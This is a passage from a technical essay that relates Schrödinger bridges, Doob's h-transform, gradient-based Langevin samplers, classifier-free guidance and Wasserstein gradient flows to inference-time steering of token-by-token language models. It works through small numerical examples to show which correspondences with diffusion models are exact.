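where $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The drift $b$ gives the average direction of motion, which depends on the current state and the time, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of randomness. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, this becomes the stochastic differential equation $dX_t = b_t(X_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$. The start distribution is usually pure noise, and training fits the drift so that the end distribution resembles the training images.

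The two end distributions do not determine the drift. *Notes on generative modeling* (Vayer, 2026) shows that different ways of pairing start points with end points lead to different trajectories, some nearly straight and others curved. The bridge problem selects one process among those connecting the two distributions.

### Schrödinger's problem

Erwin Schrödinger posed the problem in 1931. In modern terms, we have a reference process $R$, a start distribution $\mu_0$ and an end distribution $\mu_1$, and we look for the process $P$ that solves

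$$\min_P D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_0 = \mu_0,\; P_1 = \mu_1.$$

The KL divergence here compares probabilities of whole paths. Léonard (2013), in *A survey of the Schrödinger problem*, shows that there is at most one solution and that, under suitable conditions, it has the form

$$P(\text{path}) = f(X_0)\,g(X_1)\,R(\text{path}).$$

The factor $f$ depends only on where the path starts, and $g$ only on where it ends. Between two given endpoints, the bridge moves exactly as the reference process does, because the divergence is the sum of a term for the endpoints and a term for the motion between them, and matching the reference makes the second term zero.

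For example, suppose half the particles in a container start on the left and half on the right, and 80% of them finish on the side where they started. We want a process that still starts with an even split but ends with 70% of the particles on the left, while staying as close as possible to the original process.

| Path | Reference | End corrected, start ignored | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.467 |
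| Left to right | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.033 |
| Right to left | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.233 |
| Right to right | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.267 |

Multiplying the weights of the paths that finish on the left by 1.4 and the others by 0.6 corrects the end distribution, but then 62% of the particles start on the left. Rescaling the weights by starting side corrects that but lowers the share finishing on the left to 63.6%. A second round of both corrections raises this share to 68.2%, and further rounds approach 70%.

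This alternation is called iterative proportional fitting. Each half-step solves a half-bridge, a version of the problem that fixes only one end. *Schrödinger Bridge Samplers* (2019) notes that half-bridges have explicit solutions, unlike the full problem, and bounds the number of rounds needed. In the particle example, the bound guarantees a combined KL error below 0.01 in fewer than 13 rounds, though the first round already achieves it. For finite sets of states, the procedure is Sinkhorn's algorithm, as *Solving Schrödinger Bridges via Maximum Likelihood* (2021) points out.

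*A Trust Region Approach for Learning Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the full problem partly to this coupling between the two ends. In a diffusion model, nobody can list the paths in a table, so each half-step may require training a neural network. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such a method, in which each half-bridge is a learned time reversal of the previous process.

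### A fixed prompt leaves nothing to choose

In a bridge for text, each state is a prefix. The bridge starts at the prompt, its reference process is the base model, and its end distribution is the target over finished responses. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses this construction to give text and diffusion a common notation. Each step adds one token to the state, so the current state contains everything the model needs to choose the next token.

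Every path starts at the same prompt, so $f$ is a constant that normalisation absorbs, leaving $g(w) = \Phi(w)/Z$. The bridge is then the h-transform, whose next-token probabilities are $p(x \mid s)\,h(sx)/h(s)$. Correcting the final distribution cannot change the starting distribution, because there is only one possible start. The first half-bridge is therefore the full solution, and iterative fitting is unnecessary.

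A second reason the minimisation is trivial is that a finished response contains all its prefixes. A response that finishes as Ay must have passed through A, whereas a particle that finishes on the left could have started on either side. The distribution over finished responses therefore determines the probability of every prefix, and the ratios of those probabilities determine every next-token probability. In the two-token example, a target with Ay at 0.444 and Bx at 0.556 requires the first token to be A with probability 0.444. Only one token-by-token process produces that target, so the KL divergence is minimised over a single candidate.

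Solving the bridge problem therefore doesn't show whether the target is a good one. Suppose a user wants Ay and Bx equally often. The only process that achieves this chooses A half the time, and its KL divergence from the base model is 1.721. The tilted target, which has a 4 to 5 ratio, has a slightly smaller divergence of 1.715, but the bridge problem does not compare the two because the user has already fixed the end distribution. The earlier minimisation by Khalifa and colleagues favours the tilted target because it covers all distributions confined to correct answers. Closeness to the base model can guide the choice of target, but it has no further effect once the target is fixed.

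The connection with optimal transport also becomes trivial. Optimal transport is the problem of choosing which starting points go to which end points so that the total cost is lowest. With a single starting point, only one plan is possible, whatever the cost of moving from one text to another.

The bridge also cannot generate anything to which the original model gives zero probability. Vayer notes that the problem makes sense only if the reference process gives positive probability to everything the new process can do. Any tilt has the same limit. The bridge does not make the values easier to compute either. *Solving Schrödinger Bridges via Maximum Likelihood* states that the formula for a half-bridge is explicit but its components usually need approximating. For text, the component to approximate is $h$.

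### When a bridge would have work to do

The discreteness of tokens alone does not make the bridge for text trivial. Léonard covers random walks on graphs, and Tang's *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) has a chapter on discrete state spaces. In those settings, many histories can lead to the same final state.

Text behaves this way if the user specifies only part of the final result. In the two-token example, the base model ends with y 18% of the time. Suppose we require only that it do so half the time. One process that meets this requirement always starts with A and then chooses x or y with equal probability. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.734. The closest process multiplies the probability of every response ending in x by 0.61 and of every response ending in y by 2.78. It starts with A 66% of the time, and its divergence is 0.263. Here the minimisation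 selects among many candidates, as it does in Khalifa and colleagues' method, where the user prescribes averages. The solution is still a tilt, and because the prompt is fixed, iterative fitting between the two ends is still unnecessary.

The problem is closer to Schrödinger's when the starting point varies. With the same numbers as in the particle example, suppose half the letters reaching a mail assistant are formal and half are casual, and the base model replies in the same style 80% of the time. The operator wants 70% of all replies to be formal. Correcting only the end would require 62% of the incoming letters to be formal, which the operator can't arrange. The bridge leaves the mix of letters unchanged and multiplies the odds of a formal reply by 3.5 for every letter. Formal letters then get a formal reply 93.3% of the time and casual letters 46.7%, for an average of 70%.

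In this example, the start factor $f$ is $1/Z$ for each letter, so the bridge is an ordinary tilt applied to each prompt separately, with a shared potential. That potential is easy to find when the operator specifies one percentage and hard to find when they specify a full distribution over replies. The end distribution must also describe replies without their letters, because a joint distribution over letters and replies would already fix how often each letter gets each reply.

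The end distribution might instead be known only from samples, such as a folder of letters that a company likes. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* notes that bridge problems usually assume this, whereas inference-time control usually starts with a scoring function and no samples from the target. With one prompt, the missing factor is the ratio of the desired distribution to the base distribution, which a single classifier can estimate, as in SIXO. With many prompts and no record of which prompt goes with which sample, one has to fit the potential and the prompt-specific factors jointly.

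Unpaired translation combines these difficulties. A developer has a collection of images in each of two styles, with no matching pairs, and wants to translate from one style to the other. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that Ksenofontov and Korotin (2025) encoded the images as discrete codes and applied a bridge with finitely many states to this task. *Discrete Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching for Graph Transformation* (2024) applies the approach to graphs and fits the bridge iteratively because the general bridge has no closed-form solution. In these tasks, the reference process determines which inputs are paired with which outputs.

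### Which correspondences are exact

Although the bridge problem is trivial for text, several quantities from diffusion have exact counterparts there. One is the correction that steers the process. In a diffusion model, this is the term $\sigma^2 \nabla \log h$ that the h-transform adds to the drift, which pushes the state in the direction that raises its value fastest. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates this term by simulating the rest of the process several times from the current state, much as rollouts estimate the value of a prefix.

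The drift correction follows from the same ratio of values that gives the next-token rule. Over a short step from $X$ to $X'$, the rule multiplies the Gaussian transition probability by

$$\frac{h(X')}{h(X)} \approx \exp\big(\nabla \log h(X)\cdot(X'-X)\big).$$

Multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential of this kind shifts its mean by the variance times the slope. The variance of the step is $\sigma^2\delta$, so the shift is $\sigma^2\delta\,\nabla\log h$, which is the added drift times the step length. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states this result with an extra logarithm. Its value function is already $\log h$, so the correction is the gradient of that function, not the gradient of its logarithm.

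For example, a process that starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time with no drift and $\sigma = 1$ ends in a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting that distribution by the potential $e^{ax}$ moves its mean to $a$. The exact correction is a constant drift of $a$, which moves the mean from 0 to $a$ in one unit of time.

The amount of steering also has an exact counterpart. If $u_t$ is the added drift, Girsanov's theorem gives

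$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\|u_t(X_t)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt\right].$$

This is the drift energy, and it equals $a^2/2$ in the example. For text, the divergence is likewise a sum over steps. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_{t-1} \sim q}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})\big)\big],$$

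where $s_{t-1}$ is the prefix before token $t$. In the two-token example, the first token contributes 0.306. The second contributes ln 10 after A and ln 2 after B, which average 1.408 under the target. The total is 1.715, the divergence of the target from the base model. The average must use prefixes from the steered process. Using the base model's prefixes would give 2.287, because the base model reaches A more often.

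The quadratic form of the drift energy is only approximate for a token-by-token model, because the probabilities can change a lot at a single token. In diffusion, each small step changes the transition probabilities only slightly, and the squares add up to the exact divergence even if the total change is large. Entesari and colleagues approximate the divergence at each token by half the variance of the change in the logits under the base model. For the first token in the example, this gives 0.207 instead of the exact value of 0.306. After A, where the target excludes x, the required change in the logits is infinite, while the divergence is only 2.303.

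In the Gaussian example, the energy grows without limit as the tilt gets stronger, and doubling $a$ quadruples it. *When Guidance Breaks*, by Roy and Roy, describes guidance in diffusion models as an exponential tilt of the end distribution and links its instability at high strength to rapidly growing control energy. With a finite set of responses, by contrast, the divergence has an upper limit. In the two-token example, the exponential tilt has a divergence of 0.47 at $\beta = 0.5$, and it cannot exceed 1.715 however small $\beta$ becomes.

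The table grades the main correspondences for text with a fixed prompt.

| Schrödinger bridge or diffusion | Token-by-token text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reference process | Base model | Exact |
| Prescribed end distribution | Target over finished responses | Trivial, because it fixes the whole process |
| Start factor $f$ | Constant for the prompt | Trivial |
| Backward message $h$ | Value of a prefix, or optimal twist | Exact for the true value |
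| Reward at the end | Log-potential | Exact after scaling by $\beta$ |
| Free energy | A critic's score for a response | Analogy |
| Drift correction | Ratio of values after and before a token | Exact in the limit of small steps |
| Drift energy | Summed per-token KL divergence | Exact as a divergence, approximate as a quadratic |

The reference process corresponds to the base model even when an SMC sampler draws tokens from a different proposal, because the weights correct for the proposal.

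The free-energy comparison confuses two kinds of quantity. A critic's score belongs to one response, while the free energy belongs to a distribution $q$ over responses:

$$F(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \Phi(w)].$$

The free energy reaches its minimum, $-\log Z$, at the target. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the two-token example, a correct answer has a log-potential of 2 and a wrong one has 0, while the free energy is −0.36 for the base model and −0.765 for the target. No single response has either free energy as its score. Another proposed correspondence, between gradient flows and repeated self-correction, depends on what counts as a small step in text, which the next section discusses.

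### How generating text differs from denoising

Uehara and colleagues conclude that most guidance methods for diffusion also work for autoregressive models, but they identify three properties of diffusion that autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, lack.

Diffusion models have a noising process that runs in the opposite direction to generation. Adding noise to a finished image produces an intermediate state without running the generator, which helps with training and with distilling a guided sampler into a new model. For text, cutting a response short to get a prefix is a partial substitute, as in FUDGE's training data. Token-by-token models lack a noising process, which matters mainly because it rules out a shortcut for estimating values.

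A diffusion model trained to remove noise can predict the average finished image from an intermediate one in a single step. Scoring that prediction gives a rough value estimate without additional training, but the estimate can be badly wrong. If an image is equally likely to turn out all black or all white, the average is grey. A verifier that accepts all-black and all-white images but rejects grey ones would score the prediction 0, although both possible outcomes pass. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* warns that such estimates can be crude even in simple cases and reports that recent work benefits from varying their influence during generation.

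A next-token model has no comparable shortcut, because it predicts one token at a time and there is no sentence halfway between two different answers. According to Uehara and colleagues, autoregressive models therefore typically need regression on sampled outcomes or soft Q-learning, which trains a value model through the soft Bellman equation. Ahmed and colleagues' method comes closest to the diffusion shortcut, but it must still generate one completion for each candidate token.

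The third difference is continuous time. Diffusion samplers typically use between 50 and 1,000 steps, and a developer can divide the process into smaller ones. Because each next state is close to the current one, the sampler can use the slope of $\log h$ at the current state. A token choice can't be divided into smaller choices that are still text. But a language model has a finite list of next states, so a sampler that knows the values of $h$ can apply the exact rule to all 50,000 tokens. A diffusion model can't do this because it has infinitely many next states.

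#### A biased start

If a diffusion model starts from a random state, the tilted process needs a different start distribution, a problem that a fixed prompt avoids. Uehara and colleagues note that the correct distribution is proportional to the original start probability times $h$, the exponentiated soft value of the starting state.

Suppose the driftless process above starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 instead of always starting at 0. After one unit of time, its end distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, and tilting it by $e^x$ moves the mean to 2. The exact sampler moves the starting mean to 1 and adds a drift of 1. A sampler that corrects only the drift ends with a mean of 1, half the required shift, even though its values are perfect.

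Zhu and colleagues' algorithm nevertheless starts from ordinary Gaussian noise. This is accurate if the start and end are almost independent, because every starting state then has nearly the same value. In their noising process, the original image's contribution shrinks by a factor of $e^{-T/2}$ over a time $T$, which leaves 0.7% at $T = 10$. For fine-tuning, *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* describes another solution, a "memoryless" noise schedule that makes the start and end independent.

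Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) also keep the start distribution unchanged in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*. They pair starting noise with finished samples independently and learn a new velocity for each intermediate state, which is the average of the motions through that state, weighted by the exponentiated reward of the finished sample. After specifying the tilted end distribution, they still have to learn how to reach it from the noise. A language model with exact values already has its next-token probabilities, so it needs no separate transport.

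A fixed prompt has probability 1 under both the base model and the target, so there is no start distribution to correct. $Z$ varies between prompts, but the sampler normalises the target separately for each prompt. Reweighting by $Z$ would change the distribution of users' prompts.

#### Variable length

A diffusion model's state keeps the same number of dimensions throughout, and the model usually runs for a fixed time, so conditioning can change the image but not the number of steps. A language model stops when it writes the end marker, so the potential can change how many steps it takes. In the earlier example with the letters a, b and c, conditioning on never writing c cuts the average length from three letters to one.

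The bridge formula assumes that all paths end at the same time. Text meets this assumption if there is a maximum length and finished responses wait unchanged until then. These waiting steps have probability 1 under both the base model and the target, so they add nothing to the KL divergence and leave the next-token rule unchanged. An SMC implementation still has to compare finished particles, which have their true potential, with unfinished ones, which have only an estimated value. If the value model overestimates unfinished text, the sampler will favour long responses until the final weights correct for it.

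## Gradient steps and guidance in text and in activations

In a diffusion model, the gradient of $\log h$ at the current state is enough to steer sampling, because the next state is always close. A token-by-token model jumps from one prefix to another with no states in between, so the exact next-token rule uses differences in $\log h$ instead. In the two-token example, $\log h$ is −2.303 after A and −0.693 after B, and the rule uses only the difference, ln 5.

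A neural network gives a slope anyway. It reads each token as a vector, called an embedding, and it also accepts vectors that belong to no token. A value model therefore outputs a number for the point halfway between A and B, but neither the base model nor the potential determines what that number should be. If A is at $t = 0$ and B is at $t = 1$ on a line, the function $-2.303 + 1.609t + k\,t(1-t)$ equals $\log h$ at both tokens for every $k$, but its slope at A is $1.609 + k$. With $k = -3$, the slope at A points away from B, even though $h$ is five times as high at B.

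The appeal of gradients is speed. A one-hot vector $e_x$ has a 1 in the position of token $x$ and zeros elsewhere. If $f$ is the network's estimate of $\log h$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(e_{x'}) \approx f(e_x) + \nabla f(e_x)\cdot(e_{x'} - e_x).$$

One gradient computation then scores all 50,000 possible replacements for a token. Ahmed and colleagues' first-order estimate of a verifier's average score uses the same idea. The error in such estimates can be large because real tokens are far apart. In the example, the true ratio of B's value to A's is 5, but the expansion at A gives 13.6 if $k = 1$ and 0.25 if $k = -3$. A sampler that uses these estimates as values inherits the error. The method also needs a differentiable scorer, and Uehara and colleagues point out that this rules out many of the physics simulations used in molecular design.

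### Random walks through embedding space

Langevin dynamics is a standard way to sample a continuous distribution using only gradients. Define the energy of a response as $U = -\log(p\,\Phi)$, so that the target is proportional to $e^{-U}$. Each step moves a little downhill and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$:

$$x' = x - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

With small steps, the long-run density of $x$ is approximately proportional to $e^{-U(x)}$. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 applied this to text, revising all the tokens of a response together instead of writing them from left to right.

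COLD (2022) lets the walk move freely through the continuous space and converts the result to tokens at the end. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this samples a different distribution from the one intended, because the walk depends on the energy everywhere in the space, while the target depends only on the energy at the tokens. Suppose the only remaining choice is between token A, at −1, and token B, at +1, with target probabilities of 0.444 and 0.556. Many Gaussian densities have the required 5 to 4 ratio between B and A. If the walk samples one with standard deviation 1 and rounds to the nearer token, it returns B 54% of the time. This rises to 71% with a standard deviation of 5 and 99% with a standard deviation of 20.

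In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) introduced MuCoLa, which rounds to the nearest token embedding after every step. Without the rounding, most of the low-energy solutions they found were garbled text, since a network can give excellent scores to vectors that resemble no real token. Rounding keeps the walk on real text but doesn't make it correct, because the slopes at the tokens don't determine the differences in energy between them. In the case with standard deviation 5, MuCoLa's rule would return B 54% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, 56% at $\alpha = 4$ and 58% at $\alpha = 10$. Shrinking the step, the usual remedy for Langevin dynamics, doesn't help, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ the noise is so small that the walk changes token less than once in a thousand steps.

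Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy language model with two tokens, small enough for exact calculation. COLD's distribution was far from the target. MuCoLa's was close to the target for some step sizes but never matched it exactly.

MuCoLa also scales its noise variance by a factor $\beta$ that shrinks to zero during the run. In continuous space, noise of that size gives a long-run density proportional to $e^{-U/\beta}$, which concentrates on the lowest energy as $\beta$ shrinks, so the procedure ends as a search for the lowest energy. In the two-token example, it would aim for Bx every time. Kumar and colleagues, however, state that the process converges to a sample from the distribution defined by the energy. They report significant improvements over FUDGE, GeDi and other baselines in avoiding toxicity, controlling sentiment and including keywords, using up to 250 steps per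 text with GPT-2 models. Those tests measure success at finding suitable text, which a search can do well.

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) assigns each token the region of space closest to its embedding. It outperformed FUDGE and MuCoLa at making GPT-2 write restaurant reviews about a given type of food. According to Du and colleagues, the method is correct only if these regions all have equal volume under a Gaussian, which is unrealistic for the embeddings of language models.

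Du and colleagues' repair is to drop the continuous walk and keep its gradient. They score every token by how close its embedding is to the point that the gradient step would reach, and draw a replacement with probability

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\nabla U(x)\cdot(x'-x) - \frac{\|x'-x\|^2}{2\alpha}\right).$$

The first term is half the Taylor estimate of the improvement in log-probability, and the second discourages distant jumps. A Metropolis–Hastings test then compares the real energies of the two texts, so the chain's long-run distribution is the target. A misleading gradient slows the chain but does not bias that distribution. MuCoLa cannot easily use the same test because it would require the probability of rounding to a given token, which is an integral over a region with hundreds of dimensions.

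Du and colleagues warn that correct samplers may not produce better text, since earlier methods may have been tuned so that their errors improved the output. In their experiments, however, the corrected samplers generally produced text that was more fluent and better met the control objectives.

#### Newer continuous methods

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) returned to Langevin steps in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. Their method, SEA, starts from a response by the base model, adjusts the logits at all positions together, and decodes the result. They acknowledge that the gradient is not well defined for discrete text. Instead, they feed hard token choices forward through the network but compute gradients as if the choices had been soft, so the gradient is that of a different function from the one evaluated.

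Yuan and colleagues state that the chain converges to the exponential tilt as the number of steps grows, and that they run fewer steps than convergence typically requires. More steps would not make the chain sample from the tilt, because a density over logits has the same defect as COLD's density. The noise in their printed algorithm also does not change with the step size, whereas in Langevin dynamics the step size determines the scale of the noise.

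Yuan and colleagues report that SEA achieved relative improvements over the second-best method of up to 77.51% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 16.36% on a sample of 200 MATH problems. They argue that best-of-n is limited by what the base model writes, and their results support that for small numbers of draws. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model, increasing the draws from 32 to 64 raised the average reward from −8.07 to −7.16 but left the rate of harmful answers near 44%. These results are evidence that gradients help a search, but they don't establish that SEA samples from the tilt, because none of them compares its output distribution with the tilt.

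### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance needs no value model or reward. The generator makes two predictions, one with the prompt or condition $c$ and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates from the second through the first. For text, with strength $\gamma$, the next-token distribution is

$$q(x \mid s) \propto p(x \mid s)\left(\frac{p(x \mid s, c)}{p(x \mid s)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

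At $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary conditional model. Larger values favour tokens that the condition makes more likely. Diffusion guidance applies the same extrapolation to the gradients of the two log-densities. In both settings the formula suggests the target $p(w)^{1-\gamma}p(w \mid c)^{\gamma}$ over finished outputs. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(w)\,p(c \mid w)^{\gamma}$, the unconditional model tilted by the potential $p(c \mid w)^\gamma$.

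The sampler does not reach that target in general, and the reason is visible in the value it uses. Bayes' rule turns the ratio in the guided distribution into $p(c \mid sx)/p(c \mid s)$, so guidance treats $p(c \mid s)^\gamma$ as the value of a prefix. The probability $p(c \mid s)$ is an average over completions, so guidance takes the power of an average. The true value is the average of the powers:

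$$h(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid s)\,p(c \mid w)^{\gamma}.$$

The two agree at $\gamma = 1$. Above that, guidance undervalues prefixes whose outcome is uncertain.

Let $c$ be "the answer is correct" in the two-token example. Every finished answer is right or wrong, so $p(c \mid w)$ is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The target stays at 0.444 for Ay and 0.556 for Bx however large $\gamma$ is. But guidance at $\gamma = 2$ weights A by 0.1² and B by 0.5², which gives A a probability of 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.05) = 0.138.

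Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove the corresponding result for diffusion. The order of adding noise to an image distribution and taking powers changes the result, so the guided gradients are not the gradients of a noised version of any known target. One of their examples uses Gaussians with mean 0, with variance 2 for the unconditional distribution and 1 for the conditional one, which lets them solve the process exactly. The table shows the variances from this example beside the two-token example.

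| Strength $\gamma$ | Diffusion: variance of the target | Random sampler (DDPM) | Deterministic sampler (DDIM) | Text: target's probability of A | Guided probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.063 | 0.444 | 0.001 |

Without guidance the two diffusion samplers have the same output distribution, but with guidance they differ from each other as well as from the target. For large $\gamma$, the random sampler's variance approaches half the target's. (Bradley and Nakkiran describe it as about twice, which contradicts their own formulas.)

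They do show that, in the limit of small steps, guidance with the random sampler alternates between removing noise as the ordinary conditional model would and taking a single Langevin step towards a sharpened distribution at the current noise level. The strength of the sharpening is $2\gamma - 1$ instead of $\gamma$.

The two predictions may not fit one joint distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that real unconditional models are cruder than conditional ones, and model the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian and the conditional one as a mixture. Their exact solution shows that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each component from the overall average and concentrates samples around the output that the sampler would produce from zero initial noise. Suppose the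 conditional distribution has components at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional one is centred at 0. At $\gamma = 3$, the tilted distribution has components at −9 and 9. By Pfrommer and colleagues' formula, the guided samples on the positive side are skewed, with a median of 8.1. They found both effects in large pretrained image models and proved that the concentration is bounded.

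#### Guidance with tokens

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They found gains on several benchmarks, though high guidance strengths could lower accuracy. The method has since become common in models that generate images as sequences of tokens, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it is not widely adopted for language model inference.

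The mistaken reading has lasted longer for tokens than for diffusion. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) notes that later analyses found it generally incorrect for diffusion, but then derives the same formula for a token-by-token image model by multiplying the guided next-token distributions. The derivation leaves out the constants that normalise each step. In the two-token example at $\gamma = 2$, the constant for the second token is 10 after A and 2 after B, so Ay is five times too rare relative to Bx. As with blocked dead ends, weighting each finished response by the product of its constants would restore the target.

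Guidance seems to help image-token generation for reasons unrelated to sharpening a posterior. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, studied three models with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. When they always chose the most likely token from the conditional prediction, the images were almost a single colour, because the conditional and unconditional predictions both ranked repeating earlier tokens highest. The difference between the two predictions contained the texture information, so extrapolating along it cancelled their shared preference for repetition. They prove that a small, well-trained transformer can develop this preference when its training images contain many plain areas.

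Practical versions for text often depart further from the formula. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) excludes tokens to which the ordinary conditional model assigns low probability, and notes that this performs well but departs from the probabilistic interpretation.

Missing the whole-response target need not harm quality. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* for top-k and top-p sampling, which discard unlikely tokens and renormalise at every step. They proved that the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and one normalised over whole responses can grow in proportion to length. They approximated the whole-response version with a Metropolis–Hastings chain and compared it with the step-by-step version on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, the whole-response version scored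 worse on similarity to human text, and the step-by-step version wrote longer and less repetitive text. Normalising over whole responses penalises each additional token by the probability discarded at that step, which favours short outputs.

Some of the poor scores in this comparison may come from chains that had not reached their target. For 512 tokens with 90% of the probability kept at each step, the paper's upper bound on the divergence is 54 nats. A chain of 500 proposals, the length the paper used, could not correct a gap close to that size.

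#### Guidance as an approximate tilt

Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, give a more careful account of what guidance approximates. They train a model that can condition on the properties $y$ of the finished output, such as the weight and solubility of a molecule. For a reward $r(y)$, the average reward after adding token $x$ to prefix $s$ is

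$$Q(x, s) = \sum_y r(y)\,p(y \mid s)\,\frac{p(x \mid y, s)}{p(x \mid s)}.$$

Each ratio is a guidance term for one outcome. If the reward is the potential, $Q$ is the value $h(sx)$, and multiplying by it gives the exact next-token rule. The method, RCFG, replaces the logarithm of the weighted average of these ratios with the weighted average of their logarithms, which makes the correction a sum of differences between logits. By Jensen's inequality, this never overestimates $\log Q$, up to a constant shared by all tokens, and it underestimates it most for tokens whose ratio varies a lot between outcomes.

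The error is modest in the two-token example. With the exponential tilt at $\beta = 0.5$ and the outcomes "correct" and "wrong", averaging the logarithms gives A a probability of 0.649 instead of 0.610. The implementation adds further approximations. It restricts the choice to likely tokens and draws the outcomes from training data instead of estimating which are likely given the current prefix. It also standardises the rewards, which makes some weights negative, so Jensen's inequality no longer applies. "Policy improvement" describes the method better than "sampling from a fixed tilt", because the average reward is the one expected if the base model writes everything after the current token.

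Peysakhovich and Berman tested this guidance method on 24 reward functions for drug-like molecules, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They scaled scores so that the base model gets 0 and the best combination of properties gets 1. The average score was 0.56 with 64 outcomes, compared with 0.16 with two outcomes and 0.76 after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The medians for 64 outcomes and reinforcement learning were almost equal, at 0.56 and 0.59, and guidance kept the molecules diverse. Conditioning directly on the best combination, which requires already knowing it, averaged 0.73 but failed when that combination was rare in the training data. On one such reward it scored −0.14, while guidance scored 0.59. Guidance takes a lot of compute because each outcome requires its own pass through the model at every token.

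### Self-correction and gradient flows

In methods such as Reflexion, a model writes a draft, receives a written critique, and uses it to revise the draft. One proposed interpretation is that this process is a Wasserstein gradient flow, with the critique as the gradient and the revision as a step along it.

A Wasserstein gradient flow moves a whole probability distribution downhill. The distance $W_2$ between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance over which one must move probability to turn the first into the second. Given an objective $F$ and a step size $\eta$, each step solves

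$$\rho_{k+1} = \arg\min_\rho \left[F(\rho) + \frac{1}{2\eta}W_2^2(\rho, \rho_k)\right],$$

and the flow is the limit as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. In 1998 Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto proved that the distribution of a particle under Langevin dynamics follows exactly such a flow, with the free energy from the previous section as the objective. For continuous states the connection between noisy gradient steps and sampling is therefore a theorem.

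Extending it to self-correction would require specifying a distance between texts, identifying an objective that the loop lowers, and showing that a rewrite solves the minimisation. A critic's score is only part of the objective. Without the free energy's KL term, the minimum is the single best-scoring response, or any mixture of responses tied for best.

The distance causes a deeper problem. Suppose the only responses are Ay and Bx, one unit apart, and their target probabilities are again 0.444 and 0.556. Moving a fraction $m$ of the probability from one to the other adds a penalty of $m/(2\eta)$, which is proportional to $m$. In continuous space, probability can move a short distance $d$ with a penalty proportional to $d^2$, so a short enough move is always worthwhile. With only two separate responses, there may be no worthwhile move. Starting from 90% Ay, the objective falls by at most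 2.42 per unit of probability moved, so at $\eta = 0.1$, where the penalty is 5 per unit, the distribution never changes. At $\eta = 0.5$, it moves to 68.5% Ay in one step and stays there, short of the target. The flow is defined as the limit of small steps, so here it never moves the distribution.

Jan Maas found the rigorous discrete version in 2011. It applies to a Markov chain on finitely many states that is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each move as often as the opposite move. Maas used the chain's transition rates to construct a different distance between distributions. Under this distance, the chain's distribution in continuous time follows the steepest descent of the KL divergence to the stationary distribution. The theorem can apply to text because responses of limited length form a finite set, but it assumes a reversible chain with a known stationary distribution,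 which a self-correction loop lacks.

The difference appears in a simple loop where each round of critique repairs a wrong second token half the time and leaves correct answers alone. Drafts from the base model all become correct eventually, with 80% ending as Ay and 20% as Bx. The final free energy is 1.981, above the minimum of 1.715. Every mixture of Ay and Bx is stationary, so the final mixture depends on the first drafts, and further rounds cannot lower the free energy.

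The Metropolis–Hastings chain described earlier, which rewrites endings, has no such dependence in the long run. It sometimes replaces one correct answer with another, and these moves balance only when Ay and Bx occur in the target's proportions.

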